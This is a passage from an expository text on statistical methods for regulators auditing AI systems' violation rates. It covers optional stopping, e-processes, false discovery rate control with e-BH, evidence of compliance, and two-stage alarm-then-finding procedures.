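The invented record of 16 violations in 6,580 conversations had a likelihood ratio of 92. If the inspector had planned in advance to stop at 6,580, the p-value would be 0.13%, the chance that a system at the limit produces at least 16 violations in that many conversations. If the inspector had been free to stop at any time, the p-value from the e-process would be 1/92, or 1.1%. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the stopping plan should affect how strong the evidence from the same conversations is.

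Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead, hold that the stopping plan matters. In a discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962), Peter Armitage considered a man who deliberately stops collecting data once they have moved far enough from his hypothesis. He warned that anyone unaware of this would be misled. The philosopher Deborah Mayo likewise says, in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), that reporting such a result as if the sample size had been fixed discards relevant information.

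Bayesians and likelihoodists hold that the plan for when to stop collecting data doesn't matter. If the decision to stop depends only on the data so far, it multiplies the probability of the record by the same factor at every possible rate, and that factor cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963, in a passage reprinted in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), that observations gathered until they meet some criterion mean exactly what they would have meant if the investigator had planned from the start to collect that number of them.

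Berger and Wolpert (1988) add two practical arguments in *The Likelihood Principle*. If an experimenter dies without recording the stopping rule, a frequentist has to guess it before analyzing the data. If the results become convincing before the stopping rule allows stopping, an honest frequentist must either continue a wasteful or dangerous experiment or give up the error guarantee.

Armitage asked whether a determined investigator could also mislead a Bayesian by sampling for long enough. Leonard Savage replied with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to prove "mostly red" draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10, which requires three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of *never* reaching that point is 26/27, and a general argument shows that it must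 be at least 9/10. Ville's inequality gives an operator the same protection.

The reply is weaker when the hypotheses are ranges. Savage conceded that if the true value is very slightly on the wrong side, a determined sampler is almost sure to succeed. His bound then holds only on average over the values the Bayesian thought possible beforehand. For the same reason, an inspector whose prior is spread smoothly over rates on both sides of the limit would eventually reach any chosen odds of breach against a system exactly at the limit. Savage's defense was that the Bayesian had considered values so close to the boundary very improbable. That is a poor assumption in enforcement, because operators who cut costs until they only just comply will have rates close to the limit.

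An e-process gives Bayesians and likelihoodists a calculation that doesn't depend on the reason for stopping, and it gives frequentists a limit on the risk of a false finding at every compliant rate. Bayes factors generally don't provide that limit. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that stopping when a Bayes factor reaches 1/alpha preserves the frequentist guarantee if the null hypothesis is a single distribution. If the null covers many distributions, the guarantee holds in certain cases with special priors but can fail otherwise, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice.

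Each side also gives something up. The frequentist gets a p-value of 1.1% instead of the 0.13% a fixed plan would have given, and the Bayesian gets no probability of breach. Likelihoodists may object that the answer depends on how the inspector chose to bet, which Chugg and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. An enforcement body can answer that objection by publishing its bets in advance. It would then have little reason to take a side in the older dispute, because an operator's expert could not overturn the finding by asking why the inspector stopped.

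### Fifty systems under twenty limits

If a regulator tests 50 systems against 20 limits each, it runs 1,000 tests. At an alpha of 1%, it should expect ten false findings of breach if every system is exactly at every limit and therefore compliant.

The strictest remedy is familywise control, which limits the chance of even one false finding. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha equally among the tests. Each test then gets 0.001%, and its threshold rises from 100 to 100,000. For a system at twice the limit, the open-ended test needs about 29,700 observations on average instead of 11,900, ignoring overshoot. Collecting that many takes more than a year at 500 reviews a week.

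The regulator can instead control the false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995. This is the expected share of false findings among all findings, counted as zero if there are none. Wang and Ramdas (2020) give a procedure for controlling it with e-values, called e-BH, in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. The regulator ranks the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least K/(k × alpha), and declares the top k to be breaches.

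With 1,000 tests and a 5% false discovery rate, the regulator can declare k breaches if the kth-largest e-value is at least 20,000/k. Suppose the six largest e-values are 30,000, 9,000, 7,000, 4,500, 4,100 and 900. Declaring six breaches would require the sixth to be at least 3,333, but it is only 900. Declaring five requires the fifth to be at least 4,000, and it is 4,100, so the regulator declares five breaches. Under familywise control at the same 5%, only the first would count.

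Wang and Ramdas prove that this guarantee holds however the e-values depend on one another. The original procedure uses p-values, which must be independent or positively related in a particular way. This matters here because reviewers would judge the same conversations under all twenty limits, and several operators may build on the same underlying model. However, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the target, so e-BH misses breaches that a more powerful method could find.

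*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that collecting more data can also lose a finding. Suppose a regulator tests two systems with alpha set at 1%. Declaring only one in breach requires an e-value of at least 200 for that system, while declaring both requires at least 100 for each. The first system reaches 150 while the second is at 80. A month later, the first has fallen to 80 and the second has risen to 150. The regulator can declare neither in breach, although it could have declared both if it had stopped testing the first at 150.

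Using each system's highest value so far would avoid this, but Tavyrikov and colleagues construct a case in which doing so raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08 times its target. They restore the guarantee by shrinking the peaks, for example by taking the square root and subtracting 1, which turns a peak of 10,000 into 99. In their simulations, this noticeably reduced the number of real effects found. The Bonferroni correction works with the unadjusted peaks, because Ville's inequality covers each test's peak separately.

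The false discovery rate is reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, but a weak basis for penalties. In the example, the operator at 4,100 is declared in breach only because four other results were worse. For findings, it is better to treat each operator's twenty limits as one family. Each test then has a false-alarm risk of at most 0.05% and a threshold of 2,000, so an operator with one system has at most a 1% risk of any false finding. Across the fifty systems, the regulator would expect at most 0.5 false findings.

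### What shows compliance

Failing to find a breach does not prove compliance, whether the test reaches the SPRT's lower boundary or runs out of time. Chugg and colleagues point out that even a very small e-value need not support the null hypothesis, since someone who never bets against the null makes no money even when it is false.

An inspector also cannot declare a breach on a near miss, such as when the review budget runs out with the e-process at 60 and the threshold is 100. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers one last step, which is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and reject the null if it is at most 0.6. The false-finding risk stays within 1%, provided the inspector does this only once. The step is statistically sound, but no company would accept a penalty that depended on a random number.

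Showing compliance requires testing the opposite claim, that the rate is at or above the limit. The simplest evidence is a long clean record. If the limit is 1 violation per 1,000 conversations, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a violation, so 3,000 clean conversations show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues note that practitioners often assemble as few as 10 to 50 test cases. Even if 50 cases were a random sample and all were clean, they would show only that the rate was below about 5.8%.

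A clean run of 3,000 is a harsh requirement, though, because a system whose violation rate is half the limit will fail it 78% of the time. The inspector can allow some violations by taking a larger sample, but must fix its size beforehand. Each row below gives the same 95% confidence.

| Violations allowed | Observations needed | Chance that a system at half the limit passes | Chance that a system at a tenth of the limit passes |
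|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | over 99% |

An operator that wants a certificate therefore has good reason to stay far below the limit. As with the repaired reactor software, the regulator must also count every attempt, and a pass covers only the version and period the inspector sampled.

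Many systems will end up with neither a finding of breach nor proof of compliance. A regulator should publish "not resolved" as a separate result, because the public will otherwise assume these systems passed.

### An alarm first, then a finding

A regulator can declare a breach at a single threshold, or it can open an inquiry at a lower threshold and base the finding on fresh data, as after a CUSUM alarm. Suppose the first stage is an SPRT with a 10% false-alarm risk and a 5% chance of missing a system at twice the limit. The second stage is the usual SPRT, with a 1% false-alarm risk and a 10% chance of missing such a system, and uses only new observations. A system at the limit then has a 0.1% risk of a false finding, and one at twice the limit has an 85.5% chance of being caught. The table compares this with a single SPRT with the same overall error risks, ignoring overshoot.

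| | Single threshold | Alarm, then fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Average observations, system at twice the limit | 14,200 | 14,500 |
| Average observations, system at the limit | 6,300 | 8,500 |

The single threshold needs fewer observations than the two-stage rule, as Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem implies. The difference is trivial for a system in breach, but the two-stage rule requires reviewing about a third more observations when a system is at the limit.

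The extra review protects operators against mistakes that alpha doesn't cover. An inspector may have picked a system because it looked the worst of 1,000, or started counting from the point where a CUSUM was last at zero. Fresh data remove both kinds of selection. If all 1,000 tests involve systems exactly at the limit, about 100 will raise an alarm, but only one false finding should follow instead of ten. The inquiry also gives the operator time to challenge the definition of a violation or the way the inspector drew the sample.

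A first-stage alarm should not be announced as an accusation of breach. In the earlier mix of 50 offenders and 950 compliant systems at the limit, the first stage would flag about 47 offenders and 95 compliant systems, so two thirds of the inquiries would concern the latter. After the second stage, about 98% of breach findings would be correct.

The second stage should use different reviewers, because fresh conversations don't help if the same faulty classifier labels them. These reviewers shouldn't know which system they are judging or that it triggered an alarm. If the operator repairs the system during the inquiry, the inspector can draw the new sample from unreviewed stored conversations with the version that triggered the alarm.

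The regulator doesn't always have to discard the first-stage evidence, because an e-process can continue from one study to the next. If an e-process planned in advance stood at 20 when the inquiry opened, the new data would need to supply only a factor of 5 to reach 100. This saves months, but any labeling error in the first batch carries over into the finding. That risk is probably worth taking for an order to repair a system quickly, but before imposing a large fine, the regulator should require the e-process to reach 100 on the new data alone.
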